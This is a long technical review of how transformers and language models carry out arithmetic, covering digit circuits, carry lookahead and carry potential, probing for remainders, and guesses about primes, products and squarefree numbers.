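*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that how a tokenizer splits the answer determines what a model learns to compute. Training corrects a model one token at a time. If the answer 578 is a single token, the forward pass at the equals sign has to predict all three digits at once, and a random guess is right one time in 1,000. If each digit is a token, the same pass only has to predict one digit, with ten possibilities.

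To test this, they trained four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit sums. Each model received numbers either whole or as single digits and, independently of that, wrote its answers in one of the same two formats. Digits were ordered units first, so no digit depended on a later one.

The team then probed the residual stream at the equals sign. In models that wrote single digits, a probe could read the units digit, which the model was about to write, but its accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance in every layer. In models that wrote whole answers, a probe could read all three digits by the last layer. The input format had little effect on this pattern, but it did affect how often the models added correctly. Among models that wrote whole answers, the best checkpoints got 98.9% of sums right with single-digit inputs and 85.3% with whole-number inputs. Splitting numbers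 into several tokens also led Fu and colleagues' addition models to develop periodic features in their embeddings.

These models did not write digits in the usual order, so computing later digits early would not have helped them. In the usual order it would help, because the first digit can depend on a carry from the later ones.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

A carry links one digit column to the next, so it helps to know whether models process the columns separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that each handle a single digit position. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which write a three-digit answer as one token, so tokenization can't account for any separation by digit.

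The researchers used 1,000 sums without carries. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, for example, all have 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron scores highly for the units if its activation is similar on sums that add the same units digits and different on sums that don't. The neurons that score above a threshold form the "units circuit", and the researchers found circuits for the tens and hundreds in the same way.

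They then patched one circuit at a time. If the model is adding 347 + 231 = 578 and its units circuit receives the activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the intended number, at the best threshold for each circuit:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
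| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The digits are therefore at least partly separable, but the patches were not precise. In Llama 3 8B, patching the units circuit lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points and raised the probability of the intended answer by only 31. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained about 18 points, and the remaining 30 or so went to other numbers. The circuits are also very large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, whereas 28 neurons in a single layer do much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B.

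Some of the highest-scoring neurons look like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. One neuron in the units circuit responds to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that such heuristics may be parts of digit circuits, though they base this on a small qualitative study.

Researchers also tested whether a circuit passes on a carry. In 347 + 415 = 762, the units add up to 12. If the units circuit held both the 2 and the carry, patching it into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 582. If it held only the 2, the answer should be 572. In Llama 3 8B, answers without the carry gained far more probability, so the carry seems to come from somewhere else.

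This result is also hard to explain if the model simply combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum. The patch should leave the estimate near 578, so the model should answer 582, the closest number to 578 that ends in 2. The tens digit may therefore have its own code in this model.

### One digit of lookahead

Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B write single digits, so they need the carry into the hundreds before they write the tens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models consider only the next column to the right. If t is the total of the tens digits, the carry into the hundreds is one of these:

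t/10, rounded down (if the units produce no carry)

(t + 1)/10, rounded down (if they do)

When both give the same result, one digit of lookahead is enough. When they differ, a model that ignores the units has to guess.

In 147 + 293 = 440, the tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 whatever the units digits are.

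In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 3 or 4, depending on whether the units carry. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the units carry 1 into the tens, which become 10 and carry 1 into the hundreds, giving 402. The sums 555 + 444 and 555 + 445 are ambiguous in the same way, since their tens and hundreds digits each add up to 9.

Baeumel and colleagues tested the models on 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right.

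| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, and tens don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

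The errors are concentrated where the tens digits add up to 9, as predicted. Llama 3 8B, which writes these answers as one token, got at least 99% right in every row.

However, the models do better than guessing. If Mistral had no information about the units and assumed a carry in 77% of ambiguous sums, it would be right in 77% of the sums where the units carry, but in only 23% of those where they don't. It was actually right in 71% of the sums where the units don't carry. All three models must therefore use the units to some extent, though unreliably.

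One digit of lookahead describes well where these models fail, but it isn't a strict limit on what they can do, as their overall accuracy also indicates. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one digit of lookahead would give 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, but they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, so guessing in those cases would give only 95% accuracy. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8%.

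Probes provide some further evidence. While Mistral and Gemma are producing the hundreds digit, a probe can read the tens digit of the answer much better than the units digit, for which accuracy stays below 24% in every layer. But the model needs the carry from the units, and the units digit of the answer doesn't determine it, because 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 both end in 2 and only 7 + 5 produces a carry. A probe for whether the units add up to at least 10 would be a more direct test.

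The best evidence about the mechanism comes from patching Gemma 2 9B. The researchers took the tens circuit's activations from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, and put them into 347 + 231. On 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit (here 5) fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of the next digit up (here 6) rose by 48.8. A similar patch in Llama 3 8B had mostly changed the tens digit and left the hundreds digit unchanged. This difference makes sense if each circuit computes what its forward pass requires, since Llama has to produce the tens digit in that pass, whereas Gemma only has to compute whether the tens carry.

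An early mistake also affects the digits that follow. When a model begins the answer to 246 + 155 with 3 instead of 4, it tends to write 391 rather than 301. Since 391 is close to the true sum of 401, the model still seems to have information about the sum's magnitude after writing the wrong digit.

Carries are harder to predict when more numbers are added. With four numbers, the units can carry up to 3 into the tens, so the carry into the hundreds is uncertain whenever the tens total ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry could be 2 or 3. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as this account predicts.

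Llama 3 has the same difficulty when the answer needs two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token is 223 rather than 222 because 382 + 634 is more than 1,000. Here the carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, whose digits add to 9. In such sums, Llama 3 70B got the last digit of the first token right 48% of the time, compared with 67% when the carry came directly from the hundreds and 79% when there was no carry. Limited lookahead explains only some of the errors, since the model made many even without carries.

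### The carry potential

The carry doesn't have to be either known or unknown. In Wen and colleagues' account, a model estimates it as a continuous quantity and rounds down. They call this quantity the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ is the total of the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, which is the same as 0.47 + 0.55. This rounds down to 1, the correct carry. For 256 + 142, the potential is 0.98, which rounds down to 0. The two potentials are only 0.04 apart, so a small error in the estimate can produce the wrong carry in either sum. For 147 + 293, the potential is 1.40, so a small error would not change the carry.

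Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate equals the potential Φ plus normally distributed noise. They fitted the size of the noise to Qwen3-4B's errors on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and got a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that noise level, the carry would be wrong about 34% of the time when Φ is 1.02, 16% when it is 1.05 and 2% when it is 1.10.

The model's errors fit this pattern fairly well. They were most frequent when the potential was near 1 or 2 and least frequent around 0.5 and 1.5. The fitted curve had an R² of 0.80. At the digit position studied most closely, 93% of wrong digits were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern. The fitted noise grew with the number of terms, from 0.05 for three terms to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

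One digit of lookahead would also make errors cluster near whole numbers, because the carry potential is always close to 1 when two numbers are added and the next column totals 9. Within that range, a model that ignores the units should do equally badly at 0.91 and 0.99, whereas a model that uses the carry potential with noise of 0.05 should be wrong about 4% of the time at 0.91 and 42% at 0.99. Sorting Mistral's and Gemma's errors by the total of the units would help tell the two accounts apart. The carry potential already has the advantage of explaining why these models do better than guessing.

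Wen and colleagues also examined Qwen3-4B's final layer. A probe read the last digit of the current column's total with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%. The model wrote 86.3% of digits correctly, and the researchers then used probes to check and correct its output. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry and a probe supplied the column total, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true column total and a probe supplied the carry. The model therefore seems to add each column well but to track the incoming carry less reliably.

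In another experiment, they pushed activations along the line between the averages for a carry of 1 and a carry of 2. Two examples with potentials near 2 needed smaller pushes to switch digits than examples at 1.62 and 2.36. But the model had got both of those sums near 2 wrong by a narrow margin, and a small push can switch the answer in a near tie between two digits, whatever caused the tie. The error curve is stronger evidence. Neither result shows how earlier layers compute the potential.

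Larger models may have a similar weakness. Bie and colleagues found that the number of carrying errors in several leading models of 2025 was largely consistent with each borderline column failing independently, as it would if every carry had its own noise.

### Readable remainders don't guarantee longer sums

A model might fail on long sums because it represents the numbers poorly or because it can't carry out the addition procedure. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits. They then used linear probes to read remainders at the end of the prompt "a+b=", with a and b between 0 and 999. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with an auxiliary method meant to improve the model's number representations.

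| Remainder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Auxiliary training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 10 | 87.0% | 99.6% | 10% |
| b mod 10 | 98.1% | 99.8% | 10% |
| (a + b) mod 2 | 62.5% | 100.0% | 50% |
| (a + b) mod 5 | 25.4% | 95.8% | 20% |
| (a + b) mod 10 | 12.7% | 84.8% | 10% |
| (a + b) mod 100 | 1.4% | 9.6% | 1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the last digits of both numbers are readable at this position, but the last digit of their sum is barely readable. Yet the model got 94% of sums right at the lengths it had trained on, so it must work out that digit somewhere. For sums of 1,000 or more, it could do so later, because the tokenizer splits a number like 1998 into 199 and 8. Sums below 1,000 fit into one token, so the model needs their last digit straight away, unless it first writes another token, such as a space. It may also hold the digit in a form that a linear probe can't read.

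The auxiliary training added a vector to each number's token embeddings, built from the number's approximate size and waves whose periods are powers of ten. It also rewarded the model for internal states that encode digits, columns, carries and the length of the answer. Barman and colleagues don't separate the effects of these two changes on the probe results.

The better representation raised accuracy on slightly longer numbers, those with 16 or 17 digits, from 0.1% to 26.7%. On numbers with 18 or 19 digits, accuracy only rose from zero to 0.1%. The probes used numbers of at most three digits, so we don't know whether the remainders were still readable in the long sums the model got wrong.

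Part of the difficulty may be matching up the right columns. In Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, the auxiliary method gave 10.4% accuracy on numbers of 23 and 24 digits. Labelling each digit with its column instead raised accuracy to 34.2%, although the labels contain no information about carries.

### A small network that represents the carry

Multiplication involves larger carries than addition. In 23 × 47, the units give 3 × 7 = 21, so the last digit is 1 and the carry is 2. The tens give 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 26, and adding the carry makes 28, so the next digit is 8 and the carry is again 2. In products of two four-digit numbers, a carry can be as large as 35.

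Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small six-layer transformers from scratch on such products. The networks had to write the answer from left to right without writing out intermediate steps. Three networks trained with a space token between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of products exactly right, while the one network trained without spaces got 1%.

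The spaces may help because a network predicts each digit from the position before it. When that position is a space, it can hold the carry without also having to represent the previous digit. But the spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

In the middle layers of the best network, the vectors at the space before the thousands digit form a ring, ordered by the size of the carry. The angle on this ring represents the carry itself, unlike the angle on the circles for remainders. In the last layer, the vectors group by the digit the network is about to write.

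To test whether the network uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues replaced only the vector at the space before the thousands digit with the corresponding vector from another product. The two products had different carries into the thousands column but, in nearly all cases, the same column total before the carry. The digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 46% of cases when they replaced the vector after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. The network can therefore compute a carry that depends on several columns before it writes any of their digits, so one digit of lookahead isn't a general limit of transformers.

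The carry sometimes builds up at a different space from the one where the network eventually uses it. For the ten-thousands digit, patching the space just before it had no effect until after the fifth layer. Until then, the carry had more influence at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, which the network outputs first and which depends on the same carry.

Because the column totals matched, the vector might hold the total including the carry instead of the carry alone. Patching between products whose column totals end in different digits would distinguish the two possibilities. The errors were mostly off by one and concentrated in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, as we would expect if the carry were slightly wrong. But a small error in angle would also produce a neighbouring digit, because the network arranges the digits 0 to 9 around a circle in its embeddings.

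## How much could remainders and magnitude reveal about an uncomputed answer?

A model's number features could improve its guess about an unfinished calculation more for some questions than for others, and we can often work out how much without looking inside the model. The calculations below assume a guesser who knows certain remainders exactly and magnitude approximately. A real model may have less information or may not use what it has.

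### Primes below 1,000

The 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999 include 168 primes. A guesser with no other information should give each number a 16.8% chance of being prime and answer "not prime", which is right 83.2% of the time.

Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. There are 400 numbers below 1,000 with these endings, and 166 of them (41.5%) are prime. The share is highest for numbers ending in 7, at 46%. "Not prime" is therefore the better guess for every last digit, so knowing the last digit does not make yes-or-no guesses about whether a number is prime more accurate.

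Knowing the last digit does improve the probabilities, however. We can score each probability by squaring its difference from the truth, which is 1 for a prime and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the average of this error over all 1,000 numbers, so lower is better.

| What the guesser knows | Numbers that could be large primes | Share of them that are prime | Correct yes-or-no answers | Average squared error |
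|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.140 |
| Last digit | 400 | 41.5% | 83.2% | 0.099 |
| Last digit and remainder mod 3 | 266 | 62.0% | 89.6% | 0.066 |
| Last digit and remainders mod 3 and 7 | 228 | 71.9% | 93.2% | 0.050 |

"Prime" becomes the better answer for a large group of numbers only when the remainder mod 3 is known. Probes can read that remainder from the embeddings of some language models but not others. The remainder mod 100 would not help, because the only prime factors of 100 are 2 and 5, and the last digit already shows whether a number is divisible by either.

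Even with the remainder mod 3, a guesser can't tell whether many numbers are prime. The numbers 929 and 989 differ by 60, so they have the same remainders mod 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. But 929 is prime, and 989 is 23 × 43. To tell them apart by remainders, a guesser would need to know that 989 is divisible by 23 or 43.

We can estimate the probability that 989 is prime from its magnitude and its remainders when divided by 2, 3 and 5. Near 989, about one number in 6.9 is prime (6.9 is the natural logarithm of 989), or 14.5%. Half of all numbers are odd and four fifths are not multiples of 5, so a last digit of 9 multiplies the chance by 2 × 5/4, to 36%. Ruling out a factor of 3 multiplies it by 3/2, to 54%. From 900 to 999, 35% of the numbers not divisible by 2 or 5 are prime, as are 54% of those also not divisible by 3.

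*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies heuristic arguments of this kind, which treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. Their conclusions are defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn them. Here, noticing that 989 = 33² − 10² = (33 − 10) × (33 + 10) lowers the chance that 989 is prime from 54% to zero.

Magnitude helps a little because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Below 200, 44 of the 80 numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, so "prime" is the better guess for a number with one of those endings. In each later hundred, at most 17 of the 40 such numbers are prime, so "not prime" becomes the better guess.

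How useful the last digit is also depends on the choice of questions. In a quiz with equal numbers of primes and non-primes below 1,000, a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 has a 78% chance of being prime. Answering "prime" for those numbers and "not prime" for the rest would be right 85% of the time. If the quiz included only numbers with those endings, the last digit would be almost no help.

Remainders can settle some related questions. For example, the prime 997 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 999 must be a multiple of 3. *Neural Prime Sieves* (2026) trains networks on questions like this about numbers near a known prime.

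### A network that tests for 2, 3 and 5

In *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network to recognise primes from each number's position in a 150 × 150 × 150 grid. One coordinate is the number's remainder mod 150, and the other two together show how many times 150 goes into it. Like all but one of the networks in the experiments below, this network was built or trained for a single task and is not a language model.

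The network was trained on numbers up to one million and tested on numbers from one to three million. It correctly classified 99.9% of the primes and 79.0% of the non-primes. Checking only for factors of 2, 3 and 5, the prime factors of 150, would correctly classify every prime in that range and 78.8% of the non-primes. The network wrongly classified 71% of the numbers with exactly two prime factors, such as 989, as prime.

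Lee and Kim suggest that the network recognises deeper mathematical properties, because it did about as well when trained without any numbers below 10,000. But a network can learn to check for factors of 2, 3 and 5 from numbers of any size.

Another of their results fits the simple explanation. They varied how heavily training penalised errors on primes. With a weight of 3, the network labelled no numbers as prime, and any weight from 7 to 25 gave about the same results. If the network can't distinguish between numbers without a factor of 2, 3 or 5, a heavier penalty should switch its answer for all of them at once. A network with more detailed information would change its answers gradually as the penalty increased.

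### The middle of a product

For multiplication, remainders give the end of the answer and magnitude gives the beginning. Take

4,837 × 7,219 = 34,918,303

The last digits, 7 and 9, multiply to 63, so the product ends in 3. Remainders mod 100 give the guesser one more digit, because 37 × 19 = 703 means the product ends in 03. An estimate within 10% of the product is enough to get the first digit. The second digit requires a closer estimate, because the product is only 0.2% below 35,000,000, where that digit changes from 4 to 5.

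Neither the remainder nor the magnitude gives the middle digits. An estimate within 1%, combined with the remainder mod 100, still leaves about 7,000 possible products. To identify the right one, the estimate would have to be within 50, which is 0.00014% of the product. An estimate within 50 is easy for a sum of two-digit numbers, but not for a product this large.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found the same division in what networks learn. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers and write the answer from the last digit to the first. It soon learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the end. It never learned the four digits in between, which in the example above are 4, 9, 1 and 8. It got fewer than 1% of products completely right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

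Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the network's last layer, so this doesn't show that it used circles for the digits it got right. They did find a pattern in a second network of the same size, which got every product right. They trained it on examples that at first included the written steps of the calculation, then gradually removed those steps. This network arranges the digits in two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, as we would expect from waves of period 2 and 5. It also computes products of individual digits and stores them at earlier positions for later use, so here the periodic features appear in a network that works out the answer.

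The first network's size can't explain its failure, since the second is no larger. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck before the network learns to combine digits that are far apart. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from the combination of digit layout and network type. Wei puts the products of individual binary digits on a grid and trains a small network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network correctly multiplied every test pair, with up to 4,096 binary digits per number. It has only 321 parameters, but it applies the same rule repeatedly, for about as many steps as the numbers have digits. Its input for each cell includes cos(πv), where v is the cell's value. This wave has period 2,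 so parity is useful here too, as one part of an exact calculation.

### A distant digit of π

Remainders and magnitude are no known help in guessing a distant digit of π. For example, nobody knows how to improve a guess at the 87,653rd digit by using the size of 87,653 or the fact that it is odd and ends in 3. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), it is unknown whether the nth digit can be guessed better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

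Mathematicians widely believe that all ten digits are equally common in π, though nobody has proved it. *Digits of pi* (2025) reports that Peter Trueb computed more than 22 trillion digits and found that the count of every digit was within two standard deviations of what random digits would give. The best available guess for a digit too distant to compute is therefore a 10% probability for each value, as Garrabrant and colleagues recommend.

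A large position does not by itself make the question hard. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the order 3, 9, 7, 1, so the exponent's remainder mod 4 determines the last digit. Since 87,653 leaves a remainder of 1, the 87,653rd power of 3 ends in 3. Knowing only that the exponent is odd would narrow the last digit to 3 or 7. Remainders help here because the last digits repeat in a short cycle, but the digits of π have no known cycle of this kind.

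### What a program prints

When whole numbers are added, subtracted or multiplied, the remainder of the result depends only on the remainders of the inputs, so a guesser can track remainders through a program that uses only these operations. For example, a program might add up the squares of the numbers from 1 to 20. The last digit of each square is its remainder after division by 10. For the first ten squares, these digits are 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 45. The next ten squares have the same last digits, so the digits add up to 90 and the program's total ends in 0.

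A quick estimate of the magnitude is 20³/3, or about 2,667. The nearest number ending in 0 is 2,670, but the program prints 2,870. A better estimate is the area under the curve x² between 0.5 and 20.5, which is about 2,872. Rounding this to the nearest number ending in 0 gives the right answer.

Other operations lose the information. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same last digit, but dividing them by 10 and rounding down gives 3 and 4. Subtraction can make an estimate of magnitude useless. For example, 10,007 − 9,998 is 9, but if each number is known only to within 1%, the estimate could be anywhere from about −190 to 210.

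Loops and branches create a further problem, because a small change in the input can change which steps the program carries out. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a calculation with two loops. It starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 for as long as the result is odd. Then it halves the number until it is odd again:

27 → 41 → 62 → 31

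17 → 26 → 13

The number of times each loop runs depends on the remainders of n mod 8, 16, 32 and higher powers of 2. If n leaves a remainder of 1 mod 8, as 17 does, each loop runs once and the answer is (3n + 1)/4.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers on this task, each using a different number base from 2 to 57. All of them learned one group of remainders at a time. The base-3 network learned only the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 mod 8, which are a quarter of all odd numbers, and its accuracy was 25%. In bases 24 and 32, where the last digit determines the remainder mod 8, accuracy reached 99.7%.

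The errors in the best bases resemble partial answers to a multiplication. In base 24, 93% of the wrong answers were within 3% of the right one. On average, about half the digits were right, mostly at the beginning and end. In the odd bases, around 70% of the errors were too large by a factor of exactly 2, 4 or another power of 2, as if the second loop had stopped too early. Remainders can therefore be very useful for predicting a program's output when they determine how often its loops run. However, these networks were trained on about 300 million examples of one calculation, and they had to carry out the arithmetic on numbers of up to 12 digits.

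### Guessing whether a number is squarefree

*Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) gives the clearest example of networks using remainders to guess. The task was to determine whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because it is a multiple of 4. About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree, so always answering "yes" is right about that often.

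Parity gives a better strategy. An odd number can't be a multiple of 4, and this raises its chance of being squarefree to 81.1%. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4. The other half are twice an odd number, and 81.1% of those are squarefree. So 40.5% of even numbers are squarefree overall. Answering "yes" for odd numbers and "no" for even ones is right

½ × 81.1% + ½ × 59.5% ≈ 70.3%

of the time.

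Lowry-Duda trained small transformers with about 10 million parameters on numbers up to 10 trillion. The transformers received each number as its remainders when divided by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. Lowry-Duda deliberately chose an input that doesn't directly show whether a number is divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. In principle, the 100 remainders together determine the number, but similar networks could not even use them to work out its remainder mod 4.

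The best networks were right 70.64% of the time, hardly better than parity alone. A network that received only the remainders mod 2 and mod 3 reached 70.1%. The following calculation shows why the remainder mod 3 adds so little:

| Type of number | Chance of being squarefree | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 91.2% | yes |
| Odd multiple of 3 | 60.8% | yes |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 45.6% | no |
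| Multiple of 6 | 30.4% | no |

As with the last digits of primes, the extra remainder changes the probabilities but not the better answer. No further prime can make "yes" the better answer for an even number, because half of all even numbers are multiples of 4. Lowry-Duda calculates that knowing whether a number is divisible by each of the first 25 primes would allow 70.34% accuracy. A network that learned to recognise multiples of small squares such as 4, 9 and 25 would be right about 96.7% of the time.

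Lowry-Duda warns against assuming that these networks compute the answer. They predict it from an associated property, and mathematicians who looked for a way to compute it from the remainders were misled. A language model could likewise predict a correct answer without computing it.

### Where remainders stop helping

The same networks failed at the related task of learning the Möbius function. Its value is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree. For squarefree numbers it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, it is −1 for 929, which is prime, and +1 for 989, which has two prime factors. The networks learned something about which numbers have the value 0, but they could tell +1 from −1 no better than chance.

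*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why no single Fourier wave provides much signal for learning the Möbius function. The proof relies on a 1937 theorem by Davenport, which implies that the function's correlation with a wave of any fixed period shrinks towards zero as the range of numbers grows.

Pozdnyakov uses this to show that a standard network given a number's remainders for many primes, or its digits in a prime base, will almost certainly not do noticeably better than always answering 0. The result applies to large inputs, simple fully connected networks and an idealised form of training with a realistic number of steps. It does not cover transformers that learn their own embeddings, though Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too. It also does not rule out success on small numbers. Below 1,000, divisibility by the 11 primes up to 31 is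 enough to recognise every prime.

Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, describe a large class of functions that includes the Möbius function. Any method that can learn every function in the class, whatever the distribution of examples, needs a number of training examples proportional to the size of the range of numbers. This is weaker evidence about the Möbius function itself, because a method might learn the Möbius function and fail on others in the class.

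### Which remainders do networks learn first?

So far the guesser has received the remainders, but a network that reads digits has to work them out. In *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of network to find remainders of numbers up to about 4.3 billion from their decimal digits. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 100% for parity, but all four networks stayed at about 33%, which is chance, for the remainder mod 3.

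The remainder mod 3 depends on the sum of all the digits. When Wu and colleagues added this sum to the input, the pretrained language model BERT, which they had fine-tuned for the task, reached 100%, while the other three networks stayed at chance. A suitable wave makes the problem easy. With waves of period 3 as input, ordinary linear regression needed only 150 examples to find an almost exact formula:

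n mod 3 = 1 − 0.577 sin(2πn/3) − cos(2πn/3)

The difficulty is therefore in getting from the digits to a wave of the right period.

Charton (2024), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, found a similar order of difficulty in small transformers trained to take two numbers up to one million and give the largest number that divides both. In base 10, the transformers learned to recognise the divisors 2, 4, 8, 16, 5, 25 and products of these, which they can detect from the last few digits. They answered with the largest divisor they had learned that both inputs shared, so they gave 5 when the greatest common divisor was 15, and 1 when it was 21.

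This method scored 84.7%, but identifying only the factors of 2 and 5 that two numbers share is enough for nearly the whole score. For about 84.4% of random pairs, the greatest common divisor has no prime factors except 2 and 5, including the roughly 61% of pairs that have no common factor above 1.

The base determined which factors the networks learned first. In base 30, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, they learned 3 and 9 early. In base 10, Charton got them to learn more factors by including many more small numbers in the training examples. The networks then learned 2 and 5 within about a million examples, 3 within 7.5 million, 7 within 66 million and 11 within 225 million. The remainders that probes can read from language models' embeddings follow a similar order, though the causes may differ, since those embeddings come from training on ordinary text rather than on finding divisors.

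A network can also infer remainders from the order of the numbers. Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, replaced each of the first 100 billion whole numbers with a code for the shape of its prime factorisation. All primes have the same code, and so do 6, 10, 14 and 15. A transformer trained on these codes in counting order predicted about 40% of them correctly. It also gave low probability to runs of more than three squarefree numbers, which cannot occur because every fourth number is a multiple of 4. The network received only the codes, so it must have inferred something about this cycle from the neighbouring ones.

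A transformer can find greatest common divisors exactly if someone supplies the method. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write the weights of small transformers directly, without training. One of these transformers repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two, until one of them is zero and the other is the answer:

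(138, 115) → (23, 115) → (92, 23) → (69, 23) → (46, 23) → (23, 23) → (0, 23)

The network got every test pair right on numbers of up to three digits. The method needs no stored remainders, but it needs many steps, and the network repeats a three-neuron block 1,000 times.

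## Do language models' guesses about primes, products and programs use these features?

Nobody knows whether language models use these features to guess whether a number is prime. No study seems to have changed a model's number features while it judged whether a number was prime or divisible by anything other than 2. The evidence is better for products and short pieces of code, because researchers have intervened on models' activations during both. However, they mostly used problems the model solved correctly, so their results apply more to computed answers than to guesses.

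### Products

Juan and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on products. They had Gemma 4 12B multiply numbers up to 99 by a single digit and kept only the problems it got right. To work out 47 × 8 = 376 by hand, you first compute 7 × 8 = 56, which gives the last digit, 6, and a carry of 5. Then 4 × 8 + 5 = 37 gives the other digits. The researchers looked for both intermediate values, 56 and 37, in the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

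The model seems to estimate the product before it has the exact answer. In some layers, a probe built from long waves could already predict the product's approximate size. A second probe rarely ranked the exact product first in those layers, but often had it among its top candidates. The exact product became readable around layer 35 of 48.

They then used distributed alignment search to swap intermediate values between problems. For example, 47 × 8 = 376 and 22 × 8 = 176 end in the same two digits, so replacing the intermediate value 37 with 17 should change the answer from 376 to 176. In the later layers, these swaps almost always changed the intermediate value as intended but produced the whole intended answer much less often. The model therefore uses these values along with other information. The experiment doesn't show that the model reads them from circles, because the search can choose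 any directions, not just wave-like ones.

Wrong products are closer to guesses. When Bolton and colleagues tested small models on multiplication, Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of these had the correct parity. A wrong digit chosen at random would have the correct parity four times in nine, or 44% of the time. The other models showed the effect less strongly or not at all:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity | Products right |
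|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 93% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 68% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44% | 29% |

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average, so they look like guesses based on magnitude and a remainder. The last digits of two numbers don't determine whether the tens digit of their product is odd or even. For example, 12 × 13 = 156 and 22 × 13 = 286 both multiply a number ending in 2 by 13, but the tens digit is odd in 156 and even in 286. To get this parity right, a model would need something like the two numbers' remainders mod 20.

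Fu and colleagues could read remainders mod 4 and mod 5 almost perfectly from Llama 3.2 3B's embeddings, and together these determine the remainder mod 20. Yet when Llama gets a tens digit wrong, the digit's parity is right no more often than chance, so a remainder that a probe can read need not influence the model's guesses. Another possible explanation is that Llama is so poor at multiplication that its errors are close to random. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers and left patching to future work.

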